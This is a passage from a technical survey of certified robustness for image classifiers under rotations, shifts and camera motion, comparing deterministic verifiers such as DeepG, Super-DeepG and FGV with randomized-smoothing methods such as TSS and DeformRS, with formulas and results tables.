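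Balunović and colleagues used DeepG to certify 86 of 98 correctly classified digits (87.8%) for rotations within 30° and 65 of 74 correctly classified CIFAR10 images (also 87.8%) for rotations within 10°. A method that gave each pixel only a lowest and a highest value certified 7.1% of the digits and 28.4% of the CIFAR10 images in roughly the same running time. These angles are much larger than the fractions of a degree that the general Lipschitz argument gave for the invented digit, although the networks are different.

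Training strongly affects these results. Balunović and colleagues trained one digit classifier in several ways and tested shifts of up to two pixels in each direction:

| Training | Images fooled by 100 random shifts (%) | Certified by DeepG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Shifted copies added | 4.0 | 46.5 |
| Attacks with pixel noise | 45.5 | 20.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 77.0 |

When the network was trained on shifted copies alone, random shifts fooled it only 4% of the time, but DeepG could certify fewer than half of the images. Adding pixel-noise attacks during training raised the certified share by 30 percentage points. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack between the lines acts like pixel noise in the verifier's calculations, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to certify.

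DeepG also handled a residual network with 312,000 neurons, certifying 91.1% of the images for rotations within 2°. The verifier took 528 seconds per image, while calculating the pixel lines took only about 25 seconds, so analyzing the network took most of the time.

### Relaxing each operation separately

Semantify-NN, a system that Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, represents the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so an ordinary verifier can process the angle like any other input. But the verifier has to relax each operation in the rotation formula separately, including the sines, cosines, absolute values and products. DeepG instead treats the whole sequence of operations as one curve and fits lines to it.

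Balunović and colleagues tested how much precision is lost by relaxing each operation separately. They built their own version of this approach, with linear bounds for every addition and multiplication. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, it certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG. For scaling by up to 4%, the figures were 23% and 75%.

This comparison did not include Semantify-NN itself. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, call Semantify-NN strictly less precise than DeepG and note that it handles only one transformation that requires interpolation, rotation. Cohen and colleagues left it out of their tests because earlier work had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than Yang and colleagues' method.

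### Two lines on each side

A single line fits poorly if the pixel curve has a sharp bend. Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines on each side:

$$\max_{j}\,\{\underline{a}_j\theta+\underline{b}_j\} \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \min_{j}\,\{\overline{a}_j\theta+\overline{b}_j\}.$$

Batten and colleagues use two lines in their experiments. The program divides the interval in half and fits one line to the samples in each half, but requires both lines to stay below the samples over the whole interval. It then shifts the pair as DeepG does. The allowed set stays convex, which verifiers need, but the bounds cannot follow a curve that rises and falls many times. Batten and colleagues find that the bounds work best for curves with a single sharp peak or trough.

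On a small convolutional network for digits, with no input splitting, the verifier VENUS certified 20% of images for rotations within 10° using single lines as bounds and 48% using double lines. Double lines also cut the average time from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because the tighter bounds made verification easier. VENUS uses mixed-integer linear programming, which can settle every case within the given bounds but can take a very long time.

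Single lines can also cause false alarms. When Batten and colleagues tested shearing on a small fully connected network, VENUS reported failures for 80% of the 50 images with single lines and 74% with double lines, and it certified the rest. A certificate rules out any real failure, so for the 3 images certified only with double lines, the failures reported with single lines must have been pictures that no allowed shear produces.

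Some of the improvement over DeepG comes from VENUS rather than the extra lines. For digits rotated by up to 30°, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while VENUS certified 90.8% with single lines and 92.9% with double lines. For combined rotation and shear on CIFAR10, the three figures were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%. In both cases the range was split into smaller intervals, where most pixel curves are nearly straight, so a second line helps little.

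Durand and colleagues, who later extended the method to camera motion, reimplemented it with faster calculations and two lines on each side. On the same laptop, the time to compute bounds for 5° rotations fell from 88 to 7 seconds per digit and from 910 to 99 seconds per CIFAR10 image. At 20° the savings were smaller, and each CIFAR10 image still took 531 seconds.

Durand and colleagues also made corrections that matter for soundness. The program takes the Lipschitz constant to be the steepest slope at a list of candidate angles, and the earlier code omitted some of them. The constant could therefore be too small, and the shifted line could still cross the curve, so a certificate could be false even though the theorem is valid. Cohen and colleagues, whose paper came out a month before, take their Lipschitz constants from the earlier code. Neither paper reports whether the omission ever led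 to a false certificate.

### Fast intervals and networks trained to suit them

Yang and colleagues returned to plain intervals because they are fast to compute. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) calculates a range for each inverse coordinate, then for each interpolation weight, then for each pixel. The weights depend on the transformation and the size of the image, but not on its content, so FGV can calculate them once and reuse them for thousands of images. More than 99% of the weights are typically zero, and FGV stores only the nonzero ones, which allows a graphics processor (GPU) to handle all pixels together.

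The loss of precision is easy to see in a uniformly white area, where every old pixel has the value 1. Rotation leaves such an area white, because the four interpolation weights always add up to 1. For the pixel ten places to the right of the centre and angles from 4° to 5°, interval arithmetic gives the four weights these ranges:

| Old pixel | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 0.671 | 0.850 |
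| (10, 0) | 0.124 | 0.295 |
| (9, −1) | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| (9, 0) | 0.003 | 0.012 |

Adding the columns gives a brightness between 0.81 and 1.19, before clipping to the legal range. This arithmetic doesn't account for one weight rising when another falls. Making the interval a hundred times narrower makes the error about a hundred times smaller, so FGV relies on very fine splitting.

It also relies on training. Certified Geometric Training (CGT), which the same paper introduces, includes the verifier in the training objective. For an image x with label y, the program draws a random angle θ from the range and minimises

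$$\kappa\,\ell\big(f(g_x(\theta)),y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(g_x([\theta-\nu,\theta+\nu])),y\big).$$

Here ℓ is an ordinary classification loss, and ν sets the width of a small interval around θ. The worst-case output $\hat f$ combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. The number κ balances accuracy against certifiability. Training thus favours weights that keep the intervals narrow as they pass through the layers.

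On digits rotated by up to 30°, CGT and FGV together certified 94.2% of 10,000 test images in under a millisecond each. DeepG took 19 seconds per image on the same machine and certified 86% of 100 images, but it was verifying a different network, so the difference in certified accuracy comes partly from training. On CIFAR10 images rotated by up to 10°, CGT and FGV certified 63.2% of the full test set. On the 100 images used to test DeepG, both methods certified 65%.

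The method also works for tasks without classes. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict steering angles from road pictures and certified it for camera images rotated by up to 2°. After ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles was 180° wide, so it excluded no steering angle. After CGT, its average width was 5.4°. The average error on unrotated pictures also fell, from 6.07° to 5.36°. Dropout, another standard technique, reduced the error more, to 4.85°, but didn't make the certified range useful.

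### What Super-DeepG achieves

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues released in April 2026, keeps DeepG's lines but computes them fast enough to split the angle range finely. It does this by replacing the parts of DeepG that had to run one step at a time.

The first change is in how Super-DeepG solves the linear program. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up and reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample in turn as the point of contact. The other samples limit the line's slope, and the best slope is at one end of the permitted range. A GPU can make these calculations for all pixels at once and keep the best line for each.

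The second change concerns the correction. DeepG repeatedly splits whichever interval has the worst limit, so each step has to wait for the previous one. Super-DeepG cuts the interval into N equal parts at the start and checks them all together. If L is the Lipschitz constant and w the width of the interval, choosing

$$N \ge \frac{L\,w}{2\varepsilon}$$

keeps the safety shift at or below ε. This involves more checks than DeepG may need, but a GPU can process them in parallel.

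The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results for rotations. The accuracy figures are shares of all test images, including those the network misclassified without rotation. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and range | Network training | Verifier | Interval width | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | Pixel-noise attacks | DeepG | 1° | 98 | 98 | 210.72 |
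| MNIST, ±30° | Pixel-noise attacks | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 98 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Pixel-noise attacks | FGV | 0.0025° | 98 | 70 | 2.81 |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | Pixel-noise attacks | DeepG | 1° | 74 | 65 | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | Pixel-noise attacks | Super-DeepG | 1° | 74 | 65 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | Pixel-noise attacks | FGV | 0.00002° | 74 | 23 | 44.40 |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | CGT | FGV | 0.0002° | 80.5 | 63.2 | 1.04 |
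| CIFAR10, ±10° | CGT | Super-DeepG | 0.0125° | 80.5 | 63.1 | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | No geometric training | Super-DeepG | 0.02° | 59 | 18 | 3.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | CGT | FGV | 0.001° | 26.0 | 13.1 | 0.79 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | CGT | Super-DeepG | 0.08° | 26.0 | 13.0 | 1.28 |

On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified every digit that the network classified correctly, so a more precise verifier could not improve the result. On CIFAR10, it certified 65% of the images, out of a possible 74%. We don't know how many of the remaining 9% the network misclassifies at some angle in the range. Each rate comes from only 100 images, so the CIFAR10 result has a sampling error of about five percentage points.

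The 527-fold speed-up on MNIST comes partly from a better algorithm and partly from different hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG, which has no GPU version, ran on a 20-core processor. Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG was also slower on their machine than in its original paper. With 6° intervals, DeepG took 48 seconds per digit on their machine and certified 86%. Yang and colleagues reported the same certified share for DeepG, but at 19 seconds per digit.

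With these faster calculations, fine splitting outperformed more complex bounds. At intervals of 6°, Batten and colleagues' double lines certified 91 of 100 digits and Super-DeepG's single lines certified 86. At intervals of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took 0.40 seconds, compared with the 28.3 seconds that Batten and colleagues reported on their own machine. Batten and colleagues warned that splitting requires a new run of the verifier for every interval. This adds a lot of time with a verifier like VENUS, but much less with the fast linear-relaxation verifiers that Super-DeepG uses.

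FGV's plateau at 23% is harder to explain. When Cohen and colleagues made the intervals another ten times narrower, FGV took ten times as long and certified no more images. In exact arithmetic, the set of pictures for each interval should shrink towards a single picture, and the certified share should keep rising. Rounding is one possible cause, since the narrowest intervals were only 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians wide, close to the precision of the 32-bit numbers that GPUs commonly use. Whatever the cause, FGV's speed is useful mainly for networks trained to suit it.

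The TinyImageNet results show that such training can reduce accuracy. The CGT network classified only 26% of unrotated images correctly, and about half of these, or 13% of all images, received a certificate. The network without geometric training classified 59% correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18% of all images. The second network did better on both measures, but the two networks had different architectures and were tested on different numbers of images. More than two thirds of the second network's correct answers have no guarantee for rotations of up to 5°. On this network, FGV certified at most 10% before it ran out of memory.

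### Searching the network's output directly

The methods above bound the picture first and then analyse every layer. GeoRobust, introduced by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, instead treats the margin as a function of the transformation parameters alone and searches for its lowest value. It only needs to run the network on transformed pictures, so it works the same way regardless of the number of layers or the type of activation.

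The search uses the DIRECT algorithm. It starts with a box that contains all allowed parameter values, such as those for the angle and two shifts, and evaluates the margin at the box's centre. It then divides the box into thirds and repeats the process in the parts that are either large and little explored or have a low margin at their centre. DIRECT doesn't require the margin function's Lipschitz constant to choose where to search next.

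But the guarantee does depend on this constant. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the margin has Lipschitz constant K over n rescaled parameters, the lowest value found after T rounds differs from the true minimum by less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

If K is 1,000 and the result must be accurate to within 0.1, the theorem requires 10,000 rounds for one parameter and 10¹² for three. If K is unknown, the program can't calculate how many rounds are enough.

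GeoRobust therefore estimates K from the steepest slope it has observed between evaluated points, $\hat K$. If c is the centre of the best box and σ measures the size of that box, its estimated lower limit for the margin is

$$m(c) - \hat K\,\sigma .$$

GeoRobust counts the image as verified if this number is positive. This inference is valid only if the true minimum is inside the best box and $\hat K$ is large enough, but the program proves neither condition.

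Suppose the margin is 1 at almost every angle between −20° and 20° but falls to −0.5 in an interval 0.1° wide. If GeoRobust divides the range into thirds at most five times, the evaluated angles are at least 40/243 ≈ 0.16° apart, and all of them may miss the interval. If they do, every observed slope is zero, the estimated lower limit is 1, and GeoRobust labels the image safe. Engstrom and colleagues' plots of scattered failing angles suggest that such narrow intervals could occur in practice.

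DeepG also uses Lipschitz optimisation, but on a pixel curve, whose steepest slope follows from the stored pixel values and the geometry. GeoRobust would need a proven limit on the slope for the whole network. As the AlexNet figures showed, such a limit can be more than a thousand times larger than any magnification researchers have observed, which would make the search extremely slow.

In Wang and colleagues' five tests of rotation or scaling on MNIST and CIFAR10, GeoRobust verified the same share of images as a grid search. This shows that GeoRobust is good at finding failures, but not that it is sound, because both methods can miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of angles or scales.

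*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) describes a related method, H²V, and acknowledges that such a search could, in theory, settle on a local minimum and give an incorrect result. The paper identifies conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and reports no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks outside those conditions. Cohen and colleagues still classify H²V as unsound because they require a guarantee that doesn't depend on the search finding the global minimum.

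These searches scale to large networks. With an ImageNet picture and ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, GeoRobust took 2.4 seconds to analyse one parameter and 4.5 seconds to analyse four. Wang and colleagues also applied it to 18 large ImageNet classifiers, with rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. For the best of them, a large transformer called Beit, accuracy fell from 85.6% on unmodified images to 65.6% under attack, and GeoRobust's estimated lower limit was positive for 58.2% of images. The failures the attack found are certain, because anyone can run the network on the transformed picture and check the label. The 58.2% is an estimate of robustness and could be too high.

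## What does averaging over random transformations guarantee?

Verifiers that track intervals of angles through every layer become slow or imprecise on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this layer-by-layer analysis by building a new classifier from the trained network, called the base network here. The new classifier runs the base network on many randomly altered copies of the input and outputs the label with the most votes. A theorem limits how quickly the vote shares can change as the input changes, whatever the base network's architecture or weights.

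### From votes to a radius

In the original version, the random alteration is Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ, added independently to every pixel. If ŷ(x) is the base network's label for image x, the voting classifier is

$$h(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(\hat y(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves the standard guarantee. Suppose the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$. Then h keeps its label under any change to the image whose Euclidean length is less than

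$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(z(p_A) - z(p_B)\big).$$

The function z, usually written Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.977) ≈ 2.

Changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The base network may make its errors anywhere in the cloud, and in the worst case they all lie behind a flat boundary on the side the cloud moves towards. That boundary is σz(p_A) from the centre, so in the two-class case the top class keeps its majority until the cloud has moved at least that far. Because the errors could be arranged this way, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

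A program can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The program classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input to guess the most probable class, then uses a fresh batch to compute a lower bound on that class's probability at a chosen confidence level. Using the same predictions for both steps would bias the estimate upwards.

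Suppose the winner gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes. With 99.9% confidence, its true probability is at least 89%, which leaves at most 11% for any rival. Since z(0.89) ≈ 1.23, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.61. The number of votes also limits the radius. At the same confidence level, even if every vote agrees, the radius is at most 3.2σ with 10,000 votes and 3.8σ with 100,000.

### Rotations that do not add up

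The random alteration can also be a rotation. Let $T_\beta(x)$ be the image x rotated by β, and let the base network vote on $T_\beta(x)$ for random angles β. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the formula for R still holds, now in degrees, provided that

$$T_\beta\big(T_\gamma(x)\big) = T_{\beta+\gamma}(x) \quad\text{for all } \beta \text{ and } \gamma.$$

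Under this condition, voting on random rotations of a picture already rotated by γ is the same as voting on the original with every random angle shifted by γ. With σ = 30°, the vote in the example would certify rotations of up to 37° in either direction, without splitting the range into intervals.

On a pixel grid the condition fails, because every rotation interpolates between pixels. Shifts have the same problem. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right with bilinear interpolation gives 0, 0, ½, ½, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, whereas a single one-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The Euclidean distance between the two results is 0.61, and a real image contains many such pixels.

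The simplest response is to ignore the error. This certifies nothing, but it is a good defence for so little work. Fischer and colleagues tested it on ordinary classifiers, using an attack that picked the worst of 100 random rotations within 30°. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 26% for the base network and 85% for the vote. On ImageNet the figures were 56% and 76%.

### Bounding the interpolation error

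To get a certificate, Fischer and colleagues bound the length of the interpolation error,

$$\|T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)\| \le E .$$

They then make the classifier tolerate any pixel change of length E by holding a second vote inside the first. For each random angle, the base network votes on thousands of copies of the image with added pixel noise. If the bound E may fail for a share ρ of the random angles, they subtract ρ from $p_A$ and add it to $p_B$. With 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies for each, one handwritten digit takes two million runs of the network.

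The value of such a proof depends on which image it starts from. DeepG and the other verifiers start from a test image and prove that its rotated versions keep the label. Fischer and colleagues call this a distributional guarantee, because the certified share of the test set should also hold for new images from the same source. It doesn't certify an individual image that arrives already rotated. A camera on a banking aircraft delivers only the rotated image, and rotating it back doesn't recover the level one because of interpolation. An individual guarantee starts from the received image and proves that the unknown original would have had the same label.

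Two methods give an individual guarantee. The first estimates E from training images, so the estimate holds for all but a small share of new pictures. The second works backwards from the received picture, where each pixel is a weighted average of original pixels. Each average limits the values those original pixels can have had. Combining these limits gives a range for every original pixel, and interval arithmetic then bounds E over every original within those ranges.

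| Images and rotation range | Source of E | Guarantee | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | Each test image | Distributional | 90 |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | Each test image | Distributional | 37 |
| CIFAR10, ±30° | Each test image | Distributional | 22 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Training images | Both, for about 99% of images | 85 |
| CIFAR10, ±30° | Training images | Both, for about 99% of images | 25 |
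| MNIST, ±10° | All possible originals | Individual | 81 |

Each certificate holds with 99% confidence. The results are corrected, because Fischer and colleagues found a software error after the paper first appeared. The second CIFAR10 result at ±30° is higher partly because it used 200 random angles instead of 50.

The inner vote lowers accuracy on CIFAR10 because the base network has to classify pictures with heavy pixel noise. The network used with the training-set bound got only 56% of test images right. On ImageNet, bounding the error over all angles took too much computation, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among a few random angles. They state that the resulting rate, 16% for rotations within 30°, formally holds only against random attacks. The same restriction applies to the paper's headline result of 50% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

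### TSS covers the curve with small balls

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) separates transformations that compose from those that don't. Gaussian blur composes exactly, because blurring with variance a and then b is the same as blurring once with variance a + b. Brightness and contrast changes also compose. For these transformations, the method takes a vote among the base network's predictions at random values of the transformation's parameter. On ImageNet, this certified 70.0% of test images for brightness changes of up to 40%.

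Li and colleagues also count whole-pixel shifts, with reflected content filling the gap at the border, among the transformations that compose, but this isn't quite right in a fixed frame. If the row (a, b, c) moves one place right and then one place back, c is lost. Strictly, the theorem covers shifts that wrap around.

For rotation, TSS does not vote over angles at all. It picks N angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ across the range, rotates the picture to each, and uses pixel noise to find a certified radius $R_i$ around each rotated picture. The whole range is safe if

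$$\max_\theta\,\min_i\,\|T_\theta(x)-T_{\theta_i}(x)\| \;<\; \min_i R_i ,$$

that is, if every rotated picture lies within the smallest radius of one of the chosen ones. A single pixel ball around the original can't usefully cover all its rotations, but a string of small balls along the curve can.

TSS bounds the left side of the condition by placing further angles between the chosen ones, measuring the distances there, and adding a Lipschitz correction, much as DeepG does for a pixel curve. These extra angles take little computation because they require rotating the picture but not running the network. On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues took votes at 556 angles, placed 200 finer angles in each gap, and computed the bound in under two seconds.

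The next table shows their results on 500 test images per collection, at 99.9% confidence. The ordinary network has the same architecture but no special training. Each accuracy under attack is the lowest that any of their attacks produced.

| Images and range | Ordinary network, unrotated (%) | Ordinary network, attacked (%) | TSS, unrotated (%) | TSS, attacked (%) | TSS, certified (%) | Seconds per image |
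|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 98.6 | 11.0 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 20 |
| CIFAR10, ±10° | 88.6 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 53 |
| CIFAR10, ±30° | 88.6 | 21.4 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 141 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 74.4 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 2,358 |

The ImageNet result was the first certificate of its kind against every rotation in the range, with a sampling error of about two percentage points. TSS certified 30.4% of images, at 39 minutes each. It lost 28 points of accuracy on unrotated images, and under attack its accuracy was less than one point higher than the ordinary network's. The noise used for ImageNet was ten times as strong as for CIFAR10, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. Choosing more angles would shorten the gaps between them and allow weaker noise, but each extra angle needs its own vote.

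Two later methods extend this approach. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) train a second network to imitate transformations that have no convenient formula, such as zoom blur, and base the guarantee on that network. They reduce the certified radius to account for the network's error, so the certificate depends on a reliable bound on that error. For CIFAR10 rotations within 10°, GSmooth reached 65.6% certified accuracy, lower than TSS.

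*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) handles combinations of transformations that compose. For ImageNet shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, it reports 49% certified accuracy, against 28% for TSS. However, Li and colleagues, who introduced TSS, reported 50% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, so the gap may reflect differences in training or set-up more than the quality of the bound. *General Lipschitz* also computes its bound by numerical approximation, and its published algorithm makes no allowance for the approximation error.

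### DeformRS moves the randomness into the coordinates

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the composition problem by adding the random angle to the rotation angle before interpolating. For a rotation by θ, the base network votes on copies $T_{\theta+\beta}(x)$ with random β, each resampled only once. The angles add exactly, and the smoothing theorem applies directly.

For rotations, DeformRS draws β uniformly from −λ to λ. Moving this window by θ replaces a share |θ|/(2λ) of the copies, and in the worst case every replaced vote goes from the winner to the runner-up. The label is therefore safe if

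$$|\theta| \le \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

With λ = 90° and a gap of 0.9, the certified range is 81° either way.

With 100,000 votes per image and a failure probability of 0.001, Alfarra and colleagues certified 96.9% of MNIST images for rotations within 30°. They certified 91.8% of CIFAR10 images and 39% of ImageNet images for rotations within 10°. They say that these rates, though much higher than those of TSS, are not directly comparable with them. Their theorem assumes that software applies the unwanted rotation and the random one in a single step. When a camera tilts, the sensor samples the rotated scene before the voting starts, and the random rotation then interpolates between the sampled pixels. The theorem does not cover the resulting interpolation error, which Fischer and colleagues worked to bound.

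One vote can randomise all six parameters of an affine map at once, without input splitting. Alfarra and colleagues used such a vote to certify combinations of rotations within 10°, scaling within 20% and shifts of four to five pixels. The certified share was 79.8% on MNIST and 50.4% on CIFAR10.

### Free-form deformation fields

DeformRS can also certify deformation fields with no formula behind them. It moves the sampling point of every pixel by independent Gaussian noise and certifies all fields τ whose total length,

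$$\|\tau\|_2 = \Big(\sum_u |\tau(u)|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

is below a radius in pixels. The sum runs over all pixels u, so this length measures the whole field, unlike the largest displacement ‖τ‖ in the stability bounds. At radius 2, Alfarra and colleagues certified 90% of images on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR10.

This sounds like a guarantee for shifts of two pixels, but it is far weaker. Shifting every pixel of a 28×28 image by 2 gives a field of length

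$$\sqrt{784 \times 2^2} = 2 \times 28 = 56,$$

which is 28 times the certified radius. Alfarra and colleagues make the same point with a slightly wrong factor. They give the length as √(2MN) for an M×N image, or 39.6 here, which is correct for a shift of √2 pixels. For a shift of 2 pixels it should be 2√(MN).

If all 784 pixels move equally, a radius of 2 lets each move by up to 2/28, or about 0.07 pixel. For rotations, the squared distances of the pixels from the centre add up to 102,312, so a small rotation by θ radians has length √102,312 θ, or about 320θ. A radius of 2 therefore covers rotations of up to about 0.36°, in the same range as the result of the general Lipschitz argument for the invented digit.

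More votes would not fix this, because even with 100,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Certifying a length of 56 therefore requires σ of at least 14.7 pixels, about half the picture's width. Moving each sampling point independently, typically by that distance, would make the picture unrecognisable. The noise has to cover 1,568 independent directions, two for each pixel, although a real deformation moves neighbouring pixels almost together.

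Certificates for free-form fields therefore need some limit on roughness, as the stability theorems do. DeformRS can build the field from a few smooth waves, described by eight numbers in total. At a radius of 0.2 in these numbers, the certified share was 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR10, although it is unclear which real distortions that radius includes. Alfarra and colleagues also cite earlier deterministic work by Ruoss and colleagues, which certifies smooth fields directly but must solve linear or mixed-integer programs, so it suits only small networks.

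### Smoothing or deterministic proof?

Where both approaches work, they certify similar shares of images. For CIFAR10 rotations within 10°, TSS certified 70.6% of images at 53 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certified 65% at 1.9 seconds. The networks, test images and hardware differ, so the gap doesn't show which method is more precise. Smoothing does clearly better on larger images. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the small TinyImageNet photographs for rotations within 5°, whereas TSS certified 30.4% of 224×224-pixel photographs for rotations within 30°. Smoothing needs only the base network's labels, so it works with any architecture and needs no access to the weights.

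*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic guarantees against pixel noise, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes significantly more noisy copies. But cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only about 2 to 2.4 times as many copies for the same lower limit on $p_A$, so anyone with enough compute for smoothing can probably achieve a much smaller failure probability.

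The guarantee also applies to a different classifier, which is a harder limitation to get around. *Position* (2025) explains that smoothing turns the model into a new classifier and certifies that one. The base network may still fail on a certified image. A system that relies on the certificate has to take a vote over many runs of the network for every image, and abstain if the vote is too close. Without parallel runs, 10,000 votes at one millisecond each take ten seconds, which is too slow for an aircraft on approach. A deterministic certificate may take as long to compute, but it doesn't slow the network itself.

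Distributional rates also depend on new images resembling the test set. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Certified robustness carried over to the new images, both for pixel noise and for five deformations certified with DeformRS. Visual similarity between the old and new images poorly predicted how well it carried over, so an operator can't predict the new rate just by comparing the images.

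### Recent attempts to cut the cost

Smoothing still takes a lot of computation because it typically requires tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of this sampling with calculations on the network's output probabilities. They report stronger certificates with nearly a tenth of the computation, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. Their method also doesn't require training with noise, which can reduce accuracy on clean images.

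These guarantees cover pixel noise, not rotation, but most of TSS's running time goes to computing pixel-noise certificates at its chosen angles, so a faster certificate of this kind could in principle replace them. If it took a tenth of the time, certifying an ImageNet picture would take about four minutes instead of 39. TSS already avoids some votes by stopping at each angle once the radius is large enough to cover the gap.

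*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces many full certificates with a proxy that takes less compute and is calibrated against the full method. As a result, the guarantee becomes marginal, meaning that it limits the error rate across all inputs but no longer covers each one individually.

Other researchers use more computation per copy to make each one more informative. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies a radar image by taking a vote over predictions on synthesised views of the object from other angles. With the same number of copies, this gave higher accuracy under attack than pixel noise, and it also improved accuracy on unaltered images. The reported robustness gains were measured against particular attacks and are not certified.

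## Can a proof cover the motion of the camera?

The certificates described so far cover rearrangements of a flat picture. A camera on a vehicle or a robot arm moves through a three-dimensional scene, so the change in its picture also depends on how far away everything is. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point at horizontal position X, vertical position Y and depth Z appears at

$$u = x_c + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = y_c + f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

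where f is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c, y_c)$ is the centre of the image.

Camera motion is hard to certify mainly because the distance each point shifts in the image depends on its depth. If the camera moves sideways by t, a point at depth Z shifts by ft/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 10 cm movement shifts an object 2 m away by 50 pixels, one 20 m away by 5 pixels and one 200 m away by half a pixel. A single photograph doesn't record these depths, so a verifier can't work out the new picture from the old one alone. The movement also reveals surfaces that nearer objects had hidden, and the old picture has no pixels for them.

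Turning the camera about its optical centre is much simpler. Each pixel records the light arriving along one ray, and a turn changes which pixel receives a ray but not what the ray hits. So the new picture is a rearrangement of the old one, apart from a strip that enters at the edge, no matter how far away the objects are.

### Two cases with an exact formula

A homography maps one picture to another by multiplying each pixel's coordinates (u, v, 1) by a 3×3 matrix H and dividing the result by its third entry. It describes the effect of camera motion exactly in two cases: when the camera only rotates, and when everything in view lies on one plane.

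For the plane, let X now stand for all three coordinates of a point as seen from the first camera position. The second position sees the same point at RX + t, where R is a rotation matrix and t a translation vector. If the plane has unit normal n and satisfies $n^\top X + d = 0$, its distance from the first position is |d|, and $-n^\top X/d$ equals 1 at every point on it. Multiplying t by this 1 gives

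$$RX + t = \Big(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\Big)X .$$

The camera matrix K converts such coordinates to pixels, so the homography is

$$H = K\Big(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\Big)K^{-1}, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} f & 0 & x_c\\ 0 & f & y_c\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the camera only rotates, t is zero and H = KRK⁻¹. This formula doesn't depend on the plane, so it holds for any scene. It is also a good approximation when the camera translates only slightly and everything is far away, because t/d is close to zero.

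### The pixel curve of a turning camera

Durand and colleagues use these formulas to extend the pixel-curve method to camera motion. Their main example is yaw, a turn to the left or right. For a pixel at horizontal offset a and vertical offset b from the image centre, a yaw of ψ takes the value from the old picture at

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + a\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + \frac{f\,b}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi}.$$

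With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by 1° moves the sampling point by 17.5 pixels at the centre of the image. At an offset of (400, 300) pixels from the centre, the point moves 20.4 pixels horizontally and 2.2 vertically, so the turn also stretches the image.

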